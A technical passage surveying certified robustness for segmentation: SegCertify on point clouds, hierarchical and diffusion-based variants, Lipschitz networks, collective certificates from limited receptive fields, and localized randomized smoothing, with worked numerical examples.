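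A looser guarantee would require fewer noisy copies of the scan. The user could allow up to b false certificates instead of none, using a version of Holm's procedure whose first comparisons use (b+1)α/N instead of α/N. If we allowed 1 percent of a 120,000-point scan to carry false certificates, a unanimous vote would need 41 copies instead of 65 at τ = 0.75, and 1,146 instead of 1,851 at τ = 0.99. The reduction is modest, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. Nobody would know which 1,200 labels were affected, and a distant pedestrian may consist of fewer than 100 points, so all of its labels could be falsely certified.

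### Results on ShapeNet

Fischer and colleagues ran the point cloud tests on 100 objects of 2,048 points each, using a version of PointNet++, a successor of PointNet that gathers features from neighbourhoods of increasing size. They trained the network on noisy objects. Some versions received only each point's coordinates, and others also received its surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. The table gives accuracy and abstention as percentages of points, with σ = 0.25 in both training and smoothing.

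| τ | R | Copies | Certified accuracy, with normals | Abstention, with normals | Certified accuracy, without normals | Abstention, without normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 1,000 | 78 | 16 | 62 | 32 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 1,000 | 71 | 25 | 52 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 10,000 | 62 | 35 | 41 | 56 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 10,000 | 39 | 60 | 20 | 78 |

Without smoothing, the same networks label 86 percent of points correctly with normals and 81 percent without them. Networks trained without noise reach 91 and 90 percent. So with normals, at the smallest radius, training on noise lowers accuracy by 5 points and certification lowers it by another 8. Processing one object on a single graphics card took about 54 seconds with 1,000 copies and 497 seconds with 10,000.

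Abstaining avoids some wrong labels. At τ = 0.75 with normals, 78 percent of points get the right label, 16 percent get no label and 6 percent get a wrong label that is still certified, whereas the network without smoothing mislabels 14 percent. At τ = 0.99, only about 1 percent of points get a wrong label, but most points get no label.

Increasing the noise can give a larger radius with fewer noisy copies than raising the threshold. With normals and σ = 0.5, SegCertify reached 61 percent at a radius of 0.52, using 1,000 copies and τ = 0.85. With σ = 0.25, it needed 10,000 copies to reach 62 percent at 0.41. The pattern was the same without normals, where SegCertify reached 41 percent both at 0.52 with σ = 0.5 and at 0.41 with σ = 0.25.

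The method does better on images. On Cityscapes, with images shrunk to a quarter of their height and width, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 was 84 percent, compared with 87 percent for the base model. Raising τ to 0.95 lowered certified accuracy only to 83 percent. Fischer and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that noise moves the points in a point cloud, whereas in an image it changes only a pixel's colour. A point that lands on another part of the object may mean something different there. At σ = 0.25 a point moves 0.40 on average, which is a large distance in an object whose furthest point is at distance 1 from the centre. A point from the lower end of a chair leg can easily end up beside the seat, where "seat" is a reasonable label for it.

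At τ = 0.99, an attacker may move one point by as much as 0.58. If a leg point moves onto the seat, the certificate guarantees that its label stays "leg", which most people would now consider wrong. This seldom happens at small radii, except close to a seam. At large radii, an unchanged label is not always desirable.

### What the radius covers

If an attacker moves k points equally far, the certificate covers moves of up to R/√k per point. For 100 points, that is about 0.017 each at τ = 0.75 and 0.058 at τ = 0.99. On a chair whose furthest point is 60 centimetres from its centre, these distances are about 1 and 3.5 centimetres. The guarantees protect against slight disturbances of a surface but are much weaker against an attacker who can put points anywhere.

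The better results in the table, which use normals, also assume that the attacker leaves the normals unchanged, because Fischer and colleagues add noise only to the positions. ShapeNet's normals come from the surfaces of computer models. For a real scan, software usually estimates normals from the positions of nearby points, so moving a point changes its own normal and those of its neighbours. We could still obtain a valid certificate by adding the noise first and then estimating the normals from the noisy positions, but those normals would be much less accurate. For scanned data, the columns without normals are probably the better guide.

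Before an object enters the network, the software moves its centre to the origin and rescales it so that the furthest point lies at distance 1. Fischer and colleagues add the noise after this step, so R measures changes to the rescaled object, whereas a real-world attacker changes the object before this step. Moving a single point barely shifts the centre, which averages over 2,048 points, but it can change the scale more, because the scale depends only on the furthest point.

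If the attacker pushes the furthest point outwards by 1 percent of its distance, rescaling shrinks the rest of the object by about 1 percent. If the points lie at a typical (root mean square) distance of 0.6 from the centre, the l2 size of the total change is about 0.01 × 0.6 × √2,048, or 0.27. This is well beyond the certified 0.169, although the attacker moved one point by only 0.01. The labels may well stay the same, because networks tend to tolerate small changes of scale, but this is no longer guaranteed. One remedy is to use a fixed scale that the attacker can't influence. Another is to add the noise to the original coordinates and treat the rescaling as part of the network. The theorem holds for any function, so the radius would then apply to the original coordinates.

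### Noise on the angles

SegCertify also works with other kinds of noise. Fischer and colleagues tested it against rotation by adding Gaussian noise to three rotation angles instead of to the coordinates. Their network, trained with normals and coordinate noise but not with rotations, labelled 77 percent of points correctly without smoothing. With a noise level of 0.125 radians, SegCertify certified 69 percent at a radius of 0.085 radians, just under 5 degrees. With 0.25 radians, it certified 61 percent at 0.17 radians, just under 10 degrees, and abstained on 26 percent.

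These figures are well below the 85 percent that 3DCertify's certificates imply for rotations of up to 10 degrees. But the two tests differed greatly, since 3DCertify covered rotation about one axis, mostly with 64 points per object, while SegCertify allowed rotation about three axes with 2,048 points.

The three-axis guarantee also has a gap. The one-axis smoothing certificates of Chu, Li and Li rely on the angles of successive rotations adding up. With three axes, rotating an object by one set of angles and then by another generally differs from rotating it by their sums. The difference is small for small angles, but a proof would have to bound it, and the appendix that reports the test does not.

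### Later image work on abstention, noise and speed

SegCertify can be criticised for leaving many points unlabelled, needing noise that badly degrades the input, and running slowly. Researchers have worked on all three problems, but their results are for images, not point clouds.

In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) reduce abstention by allowing vaguer labels. They observed that an unstable pixel often switches between related classes, such as "car" and "truck", and that "vehicle" would be a stable answer. Their method, AdaptiveCertify, arranges the classes in a hierarchy. It uses the first batch of noisy copies to measure the gap between the network's average probabilities for the top two classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label it tries to certify. In the second batch, it replaces each fine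 label with its coarser parent and then runs the same tests as SegCertify. Because the batches are separate, choosing the level does not bias the test.

On 100 Cityscapes images, abstention fell from 7.3 to 5.2 percent. On COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs with 171 classes, it fell from 21.7 to 14.2 percent. Pixels at the boundaries between objects are the hardest, and abstention on those pixels in Cityscapes fell from 19.3 to 13.7 percent.

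A coarse label is worth less than a fine one, and a method that called every pixel "something" would never abstain. Anani and colleagues therefore score each correct certified label by

1 − log G / log K,

where K is the number of fine classes and G is the number that the label covers. A fine label scores 1. With 19 classes, a label that covers four of them scores about 0.53. On this measure the gains are small, from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff. Most of the benefit is in knowing something about pixels that would otherwise be blank.

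Merging labels into coarser ones should in principle work well for a LiDAR scan of a street, because a planner may only need to know that some points belong to a vehicle. It is less promising for object parts. The category of a ShapeNet object is already known, so merging a chair's "leg" and "seat" labels into "part of a chair" would add no information.

In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise, before segmenting it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser becomes part of the base function. Neither the denoiser nor the segmentation network needs special training. The team used a public denoiser with 552 million parameters, trained on general photographs, and removed the noise in one step because repeated steps tended to invent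 or delete objects.

At σ = 0.5 and full resolution on Cityscapes, their best version certified 65 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 34 percent for SegCertify. At σ = 0.25, SegCertify certified 88 percent and their version 77 percent. One handicap was that the denoiser took inputs of 256 by 256 pixels, so they had to shrink images of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels and enlarge them again.

The denoiser's advantage on Cityscapes at σ = 0.5 comes mostly from the choice of resolution. Fischer and colleagues had reported that, at the same noise level and radius, SegCertify certifies 86 percent on Cityscapes when the network works on images at half the height and width. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which by itself removes much of the noise. The evidence for the denoiser is stronger on Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 classes. There it reached 54 percent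 at σ = 0.5, while the best SegCertify result at any resolution was 36 percent. Some of that gain may come from the segmentation network, which was larger and more accurate to begin with.

Denoising a point cloud would be harder. A denoiser might restore the shape of a noisy chair, but once noise has moved a leg point to the seat, the point's position gives little evidence of where it started. Denoising would probably help more when the noise is small compared with the parts.

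SegCertify is slow mostly because it runs the network many times. With 100 noisy copies, it needed about 70 seconds for each quarter-size Cityscapes image, and about 30 of those went into computing p-values. A small lookup table would replace these millions of calculations, because 100 copies give only 101 possible counts.

Massena and colleagues avoid repeated runs by using Lipschitz networks. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. They constrain every layer during training so that L is known for the whole network. To change a pixel's label, an attacker has to close the gap m between its two highest scores. The smallest change that does this lowers the highest score by m/2 and raises the second highest by m/2, which has l2 size m/√2. The label therefore stays the same under any input change smaller than m/(√2 L), and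 a single run of the network is enough to find this radius.

The bound also limits the total change in all the scores of all the pixels, so the squared size of a perturbation that changes several labels must be at least the sum of their squared radii. To find the worst case for a budget ε, Massena and colleagues sort the pixels by radius and add up the squared radii, smallest first, until the sum exceeds ε². Suppose 1,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.05 and the budget is 0.1. Checking each pixel separately certifies none of them, because any one label could change. But 0.1² is four times 0.05², so an attacker can change at most 4 labels at once, and at least 996 stay the same. This collective certificate does not need limited receptive fields.

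On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 81.8 percent for changes of l2 size up to 0.1, and took about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify, running on an ordinary network of the same design, reached 83.1 percent in about 62 seconds. For changes of up to 0.17 the gap was wider, with 77.3 percent for the Lipschitz network and 84.8 percent for SegCertify. The Lipschitz certificate holds with certainty, while SegCertify's holds with probability 0.999.

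An average over pixels doesn't show how small classes fare. Massena and colleagues also computed the worst case when the attacker uses the whole budget on the "person" class. Its IoU, 47.4 percent without an attack, could fall to 11.4 percent at a budget of 0.05 and to 3.8 percent at 0.1. These bounds are pessimistic, since real images may never produce such scores, but they guarantee almost nothing for pedestrians at a budget where four fifths of all pixels are still certified.

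Point cloud networks would be difficult to constrain in this way. PointNet's maximum never enlarges an l2 change, but its repeat layer copies the pooled features to 2,048 points, which multiplies the l2 size of any change in them by √2,048, or about 45. To compensate, the network would have to scale those features down by the same factor, which leaves less room for a clear gap between the scores. PointNet++ has a worse problem. It groups points by distance, so a tiny movement can push a point out of a group and make a feature jump. The standard design therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant.

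## One attacker, many labels: collective certificates from limited receptive fields

SegCertify gives no guarantee for attacks larger than its radius R, even though a single attack of that size might change only a few labels. The collective certificate of Schuchardt and colleagues can still give a guarantee against such attacks if each label has a limited receptive field. They built it for graph neural networks and tested it only on graphs, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each paper is a node with a list of binary features, and the network labels every node. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, so the number of layers sets the size of the receptive fields. The attacker may change features or links anywhere in the graph, up to a total budget.

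### One number per label

The method reduces each label's base certificate to one number, the smallest uncertifiable budget pₙ. If the base certificate covers label n for up to 3 changed features but not for 4, then pₙ = 4. This loses no information if a certificate for some budget also covers every smaller budget. Four changes may not flip the label, but the collective certificate no longer counts the label as robust once 4 changes fall within its receptive field.

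If the attacker can make several kinds of change, the method needs more than one number to record when a label loses its certificate. For example, if a label loses its certificate after 4 added features, after 6 deleted ones, or after 2 added and 3 deleted, the method stores the pairs (4, 0), (0, 6) and (2, 3). It stops counting the label as certified once the changes match or exceed one of these pairs in both entries. Schuchardt and colleagues call this list a Pareto front. They find it by starting from zero changes and testing larger and larger combinations until the base certificate fails.

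Nothing else about the base certificate matters, so any method can supply it. Schuchardt and colleagues used randomized smoothing in most of their tests and a method similar to bound propagation in one.

### Why changes outside the receptive field don't count

Suppose an attacker turns a graph x into x′. To certify label n, we build a third graph x″, which has the attacked values inside the label's receptive field and the original values everywhere else. The label is the same on x′ and x″ because they differ only outside the receptive field. If x″ contains fewer than pₙ changes, the base certificate guarantees that the label is also the same on x″ and x, so the attack doesn't change it.

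This lemma lets the method compare pₙ with the number of changes inside the receptive field instead of in the whole graph. Without it, the result would be the naive count.

### Sharing out one budget

The attacker has r changes to distribute. Write bₘ for the number of changes at node m, and let ψₘ⁽ⁿ⁾ be 1 if node m is in the receptive field of label n and 0 if it is not. The variable tₙ is 1 if label n loses its certificate and 0 if it keeps it. For N labels, the guaranteed number of survivors is the solution to this problem:

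minimize N − Σₙ tₙ

subject to Σₘ ψₘ⁽ⁿ⁾ bₘ ≥ pₙ tₙ for every label n, and Σₘ bₘ ≤ r,

where each bₘ is a whole number and each tₙ is 0 or 1.

The first constraint lets the attacker set tₙ to 1 only after placing at least pₙ changes in that label's receptive field. The second limits the total number of changes. Because the same numbers bₘ appear in every label's constraint, the attacker must attack all labels with one altered graph. This is an integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables, and standard software can solve it.

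Suppose there are six labels and an attacker can change up to 5 points. Labels 1 to 3 depend only on region A, and the smallest budgets at which they can't be certified are 4, 4 and 6. Labels 4 to 6 depend only on region B, and for these labels the budgets are 4, 5 and 6.

The naive count treats each label separately, with the attacker using all 5 changes on it. Labels 1, 2, 4 and 5 have budgets of 5 or less, so they fail. Only labels 3 and 6 hold, so the naive count is 2.

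We can solve the integer program by listing the ways to divide all 5 changes between the regions, because making fewer changes never helps the attacker.

| Changes in A | Changes in B | Labels that lose their certificate | Labels guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1, 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | none | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | none | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 4, 5 | 4 |

At least 4 of the 6 labels stay the same under any attack with 5 changes. The certificate doesn't identify which 4, since an attack on region A may change labels 1 and 2, while an attack on region B may change labels 4 and 5.

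### The linear relaxation

Integer programs can take a very long time to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions. A label can be, say, 60 percent lost, and a node can receive half a change. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The attacker can still make every choice that was possible before, along with some impossible ones, so the minimum cannot rise. The guarantee is still valid, but it may be weaker.

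In the example, a label with budget pₙ now loses 1/pₙ of its certificate with every change in its region, until nothing is left. The first four changes in region A each cost

1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 0.667 labels,

and the first four in region B each cost

1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.617 labels.

After four changes in A, labels 1 and 2 are completely lost, and a fifth change there would remove only 1/6 of label 3. The attacker's best choice is four changes in A and one in B, which removes 4 × 0.667 + 0.617 = 3.28 labels and leaves 6 − 3.28 = 2.72. The number of surviving labels must be whole, so at least 3 survive. The relaxation's bound is one label lower than the integer program's and one higher than the naive count.

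Much of this loss comes from labels 3 and 6, which an attacker with 5 changes can't change. If we fix their t at 0 beforehand, each change removes 0.5 labels in A and 0.45 in B. The total loss is then 4 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 2.45, which leaves 3.55. This rounds up to a guarantee of 4 labels, the same as the integer program. Without this step, the relaxation can be worse than the naive count. If 100 labels all depend on the whole input and have a smallest uncertifiable budget of 6, the naive count for 5 changes is 100, but the relaxation gives only about 17. The Pareto-front version of the program avoids this problem automatically, because a label that is safe at every permitted budget has an empty front.

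### How good the bound is, and what it costs

If the base certificates come from randomized smoothing, the integer program is tight. Schuchardt and colleagues prove this by applying the program's best attack to the graph and constructing a worst-case model. For every label that loses its certificate, they replace the base model with the worst one that has the same vote share on the original graph, and this model loses its majority on the attacked graph. The constructed model has the same vote shares and receptive fields as the real one, which is the only information the method uses, and exactly as many of its labels survive as the program predicts. Certifying more labels would therefore require more information about the model. The relaxation is not guaranteed to be tight.

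On the Cora-ML citation graph, which has 2,810 nodes, the integer program took less than half a second for the smallest budgets, but up to 64 hours for deleted links and 94 hours for deleted features. Schuchardt and colleagues had to stop at a budget of 8 for one kind of change and 12 for the other. Up to those budgets, the relaxed certificate was at most about 4 percent worse, though the gap seemed to widen slowly with the budget. They used the relaxation for all their other experiments. It took 2 seconds for Cora-ML and about 5.6 minutes for PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes.

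A LiDAR scan with 120,000 points has six times as many labels as PubMed, and each receptive field could contain thousands of points, so the program would be much larger. Building receptive fields out of whole grid cells could shrink it, because many labels would share the same field. Enlarging a receptive field this way weakens the bound but keeps the certificate valid, because points outside the enlarged field still cannot affect the label.

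### From 7 to 351 on Citeseer

Schuchardt and colleagues trained two-layer networks on five graphs, using 20 nodes per class for training and another 20 for validation, and certified the remaining nodes. They repeated every experiment with five random splits. In most tests, the smoothing method removed each present feature with probability 0.6 and added each absent one with probability 0.002. It used 1,000 noisy copies to pick each label and a million to estimate that label's share of the votes. A correction for multiple tests gave 99 percent confidence overall.

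The table compares the naive count with the relaxed collective certificate. The figures are average certifiable radii, a measure that needs some explanation.

| Graph | Nodes | Attack | Naive count | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2,110 | Deleted features | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| WebKB | 877 | Deleted features | 8.08 | 309.32 |
| Reuters-21578 | 862 | Deleted features | 6.54 | 265.62 |
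| Citeseer | 2,110 | Added features, at most 21 per node | 17.12 | 971.36 |

The last row uses the base certificate that resembles bound propagation.

The abstract describes the Citeseer result as a rise from 7 to 351 in "the average number of certifiable feature perturbations". This sounds as if a typical label were safe against 351 deletions, which isn't the case. Write ω(r) for the share of nodes that are guaranteed to keep their labels when the attacker makes r deletions in the whole graph. The average is

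Σᵣ r · ω(r) / Σᵣ ω(r).

This is a mean of the budgets, each weighted by the share of nodes certified at that budget. If all nodes were certified for up to 100 deletions and none beyond, the average would be 50. Multiplying the curve by a constant doesn't change the result, so a certificate that covers 1 percent of the nodes can score as well as one that covers all of them. A long tail can raise the average a lot. If half of the nodes were certified for up to 10 deletions and 1 percent for budgets from 11 to 1,000, the average would be about 327.

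The certified shares at fixed budgets are more informative than the averages, and they show a large but less dramatic improvement. On Cora-ML, the naive count guarantees that at least half of the nodes keep their labels for up to 6 deleted features, and the collective certificate does so for up to 39. At 21 deletions, the collective certificate covers 76.9 percent of nodes for a standard graph network and 88.3 percent for an architecture designed to be robust. All these figures count unchanged labels, whether or not they are correct.

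Under the collective certificate, each individual label still has only its base certificate, because an attacker can concentrate all the deletions in one node's neighbourhood. The improvement comes from counting how many neighbourhoods the attacker can attack within the budget. A fixed number of deletions reaches a smaller share of a larger graph. This probably explains why the naive count was highest on Cora-ML but the collective certificate was highest on PubMed, which has seven times as many nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the graphs, without going into detail. If size is the main reason, large LiDAR scans should benefit too, at least when the budget is a fixed number of points.

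The program can also include limits on the attacker that the base certificates don't account for. In one test on Cora-ML, Schuchardt and colleagues let the attacker delete up to 1,000 links in total but only one per node, which more than doubled the share of certified nodes. In another, they limited how many nodes the attacker controlled and allowed 16 deleted links at each. Beyond a certain total budget, the certified share stopped falling because the attacker had no more links to delete at those nodes. A similar constraint could describe an attacker who can alter a scan only near one parked car.

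### Receptive fields that an attacker can change

The lemma holds only if the receptive field is the union of the fields on all permitted graphs. If the attacker can only delete links, the field on the original graph is enough, because deletions only shrink it. If the attacker can add links anywhere, the collective certificate reduces to the naive count.

Schuchardt and colleagues do not discuss point clouds, where their definition of a receptive field can become too broad. Suppose a network's reach is 3 metres, meaning that each label depends only on points within 3 metres of its own point. If the attacker may move points any distance, every point in the scan could end up within reach, so by the definition every receptive field is the entire cloud. It helps to count changes by location instead, ignoring a moved point if both its old and new positions are out of reach. The two steps of the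 lemma still work, except for the attacked point's own label. Its receptive field moves with it, so it is best to treat that label as lost.

On a graph, each change happens at a fixed node, but a point moved from region A to region B changes both regions. In the six-label example, moving 5 points from A to B produces 5 changes in each region, so labels 1, 2, 4 and 5 all lose their certificates. Only 2 labels remain certified, the same as the naive count, even if we ignore the labels of the moved points themselves. The figure of 4 holds if the attacker can only add or remove points, or can only move them within a region. The example of the three parked cars needs the same condition, because a point taken from one car and placed next to another may count against both. Counting by location regains some of its benefit when there are more regions. Suppose there are ten separate regions and every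 label needs at least 4 changes. Five moved points cause at most 10 changes, which is enough to threaten two regions but not three.

Moved points are easier to handle under an l2 budget. If the total l2 size of the attack is at most ε, two points can approach each other by at most √2 · ε, when each moves by ε/√2. For a network with a reach of 3 metres and ε = 0.17 metres, the union therefore contains only points within 3.24 metres in the original cloud. This bound requires the reach to be fixed, but some networks use a set number of nearest points, such as 16, at any distance. An attacker can extend the field of such a network by removing nearby points, without adding any.

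### Gaussian noise and distant points

Randomized smoothing creates another difficulty when its noise can enlarge a receptive field. The noise in the graph experiments couldn't, because it never added links. Gaussian noise on coordinates is unbounded, so it has a tiny probability of moving a point from the other end of the street to within reach of any other point. Strictly speaking, every smoothed label therefore depends on the whole cloud, even if the base network has a fixed reach. The workaround, which Schuchardt and colleagues did not need for graphs, is again an inference from their definition.

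One option is to add the small probability to the error bound. Take the attacked cloud x′ and the cloud x″ in which we have undone all changes outside the receptive field. If we add the same noise to both, the network gives point n the same label on both unless a changed point from outside the receptive field lands within reach. Call the probability of that η. The vote shares on x′ and x″ differ by at most η, so the label is safe if its vote share on x″ is guaranteed to exceed one half by more than η. With the formula of Cohen and colleagues, this means

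Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) > 0.5 + η,

where d is the l2 size of the changes inside the receptive field.

We can make η very small by widening the receptive field. The noise moves two points relative to each other with a standard deviation of √2 · σ in any given direction. If a distant point has to move an extra 10σ closer to come within reach, the probability that it does is at most about 8 in ten trillion. Summed over the 240,000 old and new positions in a scan of 120,000 points, this comes to about 0.0000002, which is negligible compared with the usual error probability of 0.001.

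The margin of 10σ matters much more than the probability. With σ = 0.05 metres, it adds half a metre, which is tolerable on a street. In the ShapeNet tests of Fischer and colleagues, σ was 0.25 for objects whose furthest point was at distance 1 from the centre. The margin would then be 2.5, which is wider than the object and leaves no locality. A smaller margin would not help much, since even 4σ is half the object's width.

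The other option is to truncate the noise so that no point moves further than some maximum, which strictly limits receptive fields. But the theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes ordinary Gaussian noise, so the proof has to account for the part that was cut off. If we cut the noise at 6 standard deviations per coordinate, a scan of 120,000 points will have a coordinate beyond the limit in about one noisy copy in 1,400. The correction to the vote share is small, but it is larger than η in the first option. Uniform noise is already bounded. In their later paper on localized smoothing, Schuchardt and colleagues use a certificate for it that limits the sum of absolute displacements instead of the l2 size.

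With these adjustments, the program handles Gaussian base certificates. The variable bₘ becomes the squared displacement of point m, the budget r becomes ε², and pₙ becomes the square of the label's certified radius. Suppose ten parked cars have receptive fields that don't overlap, and every label on them has a certified radius of 0.12 metres. For an attack of l2 size 0.17, the naive count is 0. But the budget is 0.17² = 0.0289, and changing any label on a car uses at least 0.12² = 0.0144 of it. The attacker can therefore change labels on at most two cars, so all the labels on at least eight cars hold.

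The distances in this example are optimistic. With σ = 0.05, a reach of 3 metres grows to 3.74 metres once we include the margins for the attack and the noise. Two cars would have to be more than 7.5 metres apart for their receptive fields to be separate, and parked cars are usually much closer. Changing points between two neighbouring cars could then count against both.

### Do segmentation networks have limited receptive fields?

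Fischer and colleagues accept that the approach could in principle apply to segmentation, but object that modern segmentation methods commonly rely on global information. Schuchardt and colleagues agree in their 2022 paper that for models like PointNet, whose labels depend on the whole input, their earlier certificate is identical to counting the labels SegCertify certifies. They also note that they had never tested the earlier certificate on image segmentation.

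One reply is to force the network to be local. The 2022 paper divided each image in a set of everyday photographs into a 2 by 2 grid. For each cell, it set everything outside the cell to zero, ran an ordinary segmentation network (a U-Net), and kept only the labels in that cell. Each label then depends on only a quarter of the image, so an attacker has to divide the budget among the four cells. With 153,600 noisy copies per image, the collective certificate gave the same segmentation quality as SegCertify and an average certifiable radius up to 22.4 points higher, which presumably means 0.224 in l2 distance. This average is the ordinary mean of the largest certified budget over all pixels, with misclassified pixels counted as zero. The average for graphs is defined differently, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

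The test shows that the certificate works when the network is local, but both methods used the network with blanked-out cells, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the blanking loses. The network sees an object that spans two cells as two fragments, each harder to recognize. The loss would probably be large for object parts, since it is hard to tell a chair leg from a table leg without seeing the rest of the object. It might be smaller for street scans, because a network rarely needs to see the far end of a street to recognize a nearby car. The objection of Fischer and colleagues is therefore strongest for small objects, on which the existing point cloud certificates have been tested. Models that depend on the whole input, but mostly on nearby parts, need a different certificate, based on noise that varies with distance.

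As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply this certificate to point clouds. Recent certification work on point clouds still concentrates on whole objects. For example, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies a single label per object by voting over subsamples of the object's frequency spectrum, so no other labels share the attacker's budget. The idea of a single budget shared by all predictions has spread further in work on poisoning, where the attacker alters the training data instead of the input. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses an integer program to count how many test nodes are guaranteed to keep their predictions at once when an attacker changes training labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a similar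 certificate for models that are trained on separate portions of the data and then vote. In both cases, the attacker has to choose one altered training set for all predictions.

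## Models that weigh nearby input more: localized randomized smoothing

Most segmentation networks do not have strictly limited receptive fields, but many are softly local, which means that each label can depend on the whole input but depends mostly on nearby parts. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and their co-authors designed localized randomized smoothing for these networks and first posted the method in October 2022. They tested it on images and graphs, but not on point clouds.

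SegCertify adds equally strong noise to every point, so a change of a given size counts the same against the attacker's perturbation budget wherever it is made. Localized smoothing adds weak noise near the point being labelled and strong noise far away. The weak noise lets the network recognize the point, and the strong noise makes its label hard to change from a distance. An attacker who wants to change labels in many places therefore has to use part of the budget in each of them.

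For an image, the procedure starts by dividing the pixels into a grid of cells. To label the pixels of one cell, it makes noisy copies of the whole image with the weakest noise in that cell. It runs the network on these copies, keeps only the labels in the cell, and takes a majority vote for each pixel. It then repeats this for every other cell with a different noise pattern and joins the results. With W columns of cells, the noise in a cell k steps away has standard deviation

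σₖ = σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) · k / W.

### A weighted budget for each label

The base certificate follows from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues by a change of units. If we divide every coordinate by its own noise level, the noise has standard deviation 1 everywhere, and the theorem protects the label against any rescaled change shorter than Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the label's vote share. In the original units, the label holds as long as

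Σ_d (x′_d − x_d)² / σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

The certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. A change of the same size counts a ninth as much where the noise is three times as large. Schuchardt and colleagues' method accepts any base certificate of this form, in which a weighted sum of changes must stay below a limit.

The localized randomized smoothing paper also gives a version for uniform noise, which moves coordinate d by at most λ_d. The certificate holds when the sum of |x′_d − x_d| / λ_d is below a limit. The printed limit, Φ⁻¹(p), is too large. For p = 0.95 it would allow a single coordinate to shift by 1.64 λ_d, but the original and shifted noise ranges would then overlap by only 18 percent, and the votes outside the overlap are unknown. Accounting for the overlap gives a limit of 2p − 1, or 0.9 for p = 0.95. The paper's experiments use other kinds of noise, so the error doesn't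 affect their results.

For graphs with binary features, the noise flips each feature with some probability θ. Older certificates for this noise take time that grows exponentially with the number of different values of θ, so Schuchardt and colleagues developed a faster one. It averages the network's class scores instead of counting votes, and uses the mean and variance of the winning score. The result is again a weighted sum, in which each feature the attacker flips has weight ln((1−θ)²/θ + θ²/(1−θ)). At θ = 0.5 the noise makes the feature completely random, so the weight is 0.

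### Two cells

Suppose an input has two cells, with 300 labels in cell A and 100 in cell B. The noise is 0.1 in a label's own cell and 0.3 in the other, and every label has a vote share of 0.95. The weights are then 1/0.1² = 100 and 1/0.3² = 11.1, and the limit is 1.645² = 2.71. If a and b are the squared l2 sizes of the changes in A and B, then

labels in A hold if 100a + 11.1b < 2.71,

labels in B hold if 11.1a + 100b < 2.71.

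An attacker who changes only A can break A's certificates once a reaches 0.0271, an l2 size of 0.164. The same holds for B. Breaking the certificates of both requires both sums to reach 2.71. Adding the two inequalities gives 111.1(a + b) ≥ 5.41, so the total squared size must be at least 0.0487 and the l2 size at least 0.221.

Between 0.164 and 0.221, the naive count is 0, because each label has some attack that breaks its certificate. But no single attack breaks the certificates in both cells, so the collective certificate still guarantees the 100 labels in B, the smaller cell. If the noise were 0.1 everywhere, all 400 certificates would fail together at 0.164.

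This comparison assumes that the vote share stays at 0.95 when the noise in the other cell rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If it fell to 0.90, a perturbation of size 0.172 could break both cells, and at about 0.89 the method would lose its advantage over uniform noise. The method therefore helps only if the extra noise far away barely lowers the vote share.

The benefit grows with the number of cells. With 15 cells and noise of 0.3 in every cell except the label's own, an attack of size 0.3 can change labels in at most 4 cells.

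### Keeping the program small

The optimization problem is the same as in the graph certificate, except that these weights replace the zeros and ones that marked each receptive field. It would have one budget variable per coordinate and one variable per label, so a half-size Cityscapes image, with about 524,000 pixels of three colours each, would need about 2.1 million variables.

Schuchardt and colleagues shrink the program in two ways. All coordinates in a cell have the same noise, so the program needs only one budget variable per cell. Labels in the same cell also share their weights and differ only in their limits, so the method can round each limit down to one of a fixed number of values and group labels with the same rounded limit. Rounding down weakens the certificate but keeps it valid. With 24 cells and 2,048 values, the Cityscapes problem has about 49,000 variables, and a LiDAR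 scan of any size would need the same number.

The paper also relaxes the integer program by allowing fractions, as in the graph certificate, after setting aside the labels that no permitted attack can break. This can weaken the guarantee considerably. In the two-cell example with an attack of size 0.2, the integer program guarantees 100 labels, but the relaxed one guarantees only 36, because it lets the attacker take 64 percent of every label in B as well as all the labels in A. All the paper's published results use the relaxation, so the exact program might guarantee more labels.

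### Strict locality as a special case

The certificate for limited receptive fields is a special case of this one, with ordinary noise inside a label's receptive field and infinitely strong noise outside it. Changes outside the field then have zero weight, because the weight is 1/σ². The extra noise doesn't change the label's vote share either, because a strictly local label doesn't depend on that part of the input. The certificate therefore reduces to the earlier program. For binary features, flipping with probability 0.5 has the same effect as infinite noise.

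SegCertify is another special case, in which the grid has a single cell. The method can therefore always match SegCertify with the right settings.

### Image results

The main image test used 100 everyday photographs from Pascal VOC at half size. The network was a U-Net with a ResNet-18 backbone, trained on noisy images. Schuchardt and colleagues compared localized smoothing on a 3 by 5 grid with SegCertify over many noise levels. They changed SegCertify slightly to give each pixel its own radius instead of one shared by all.

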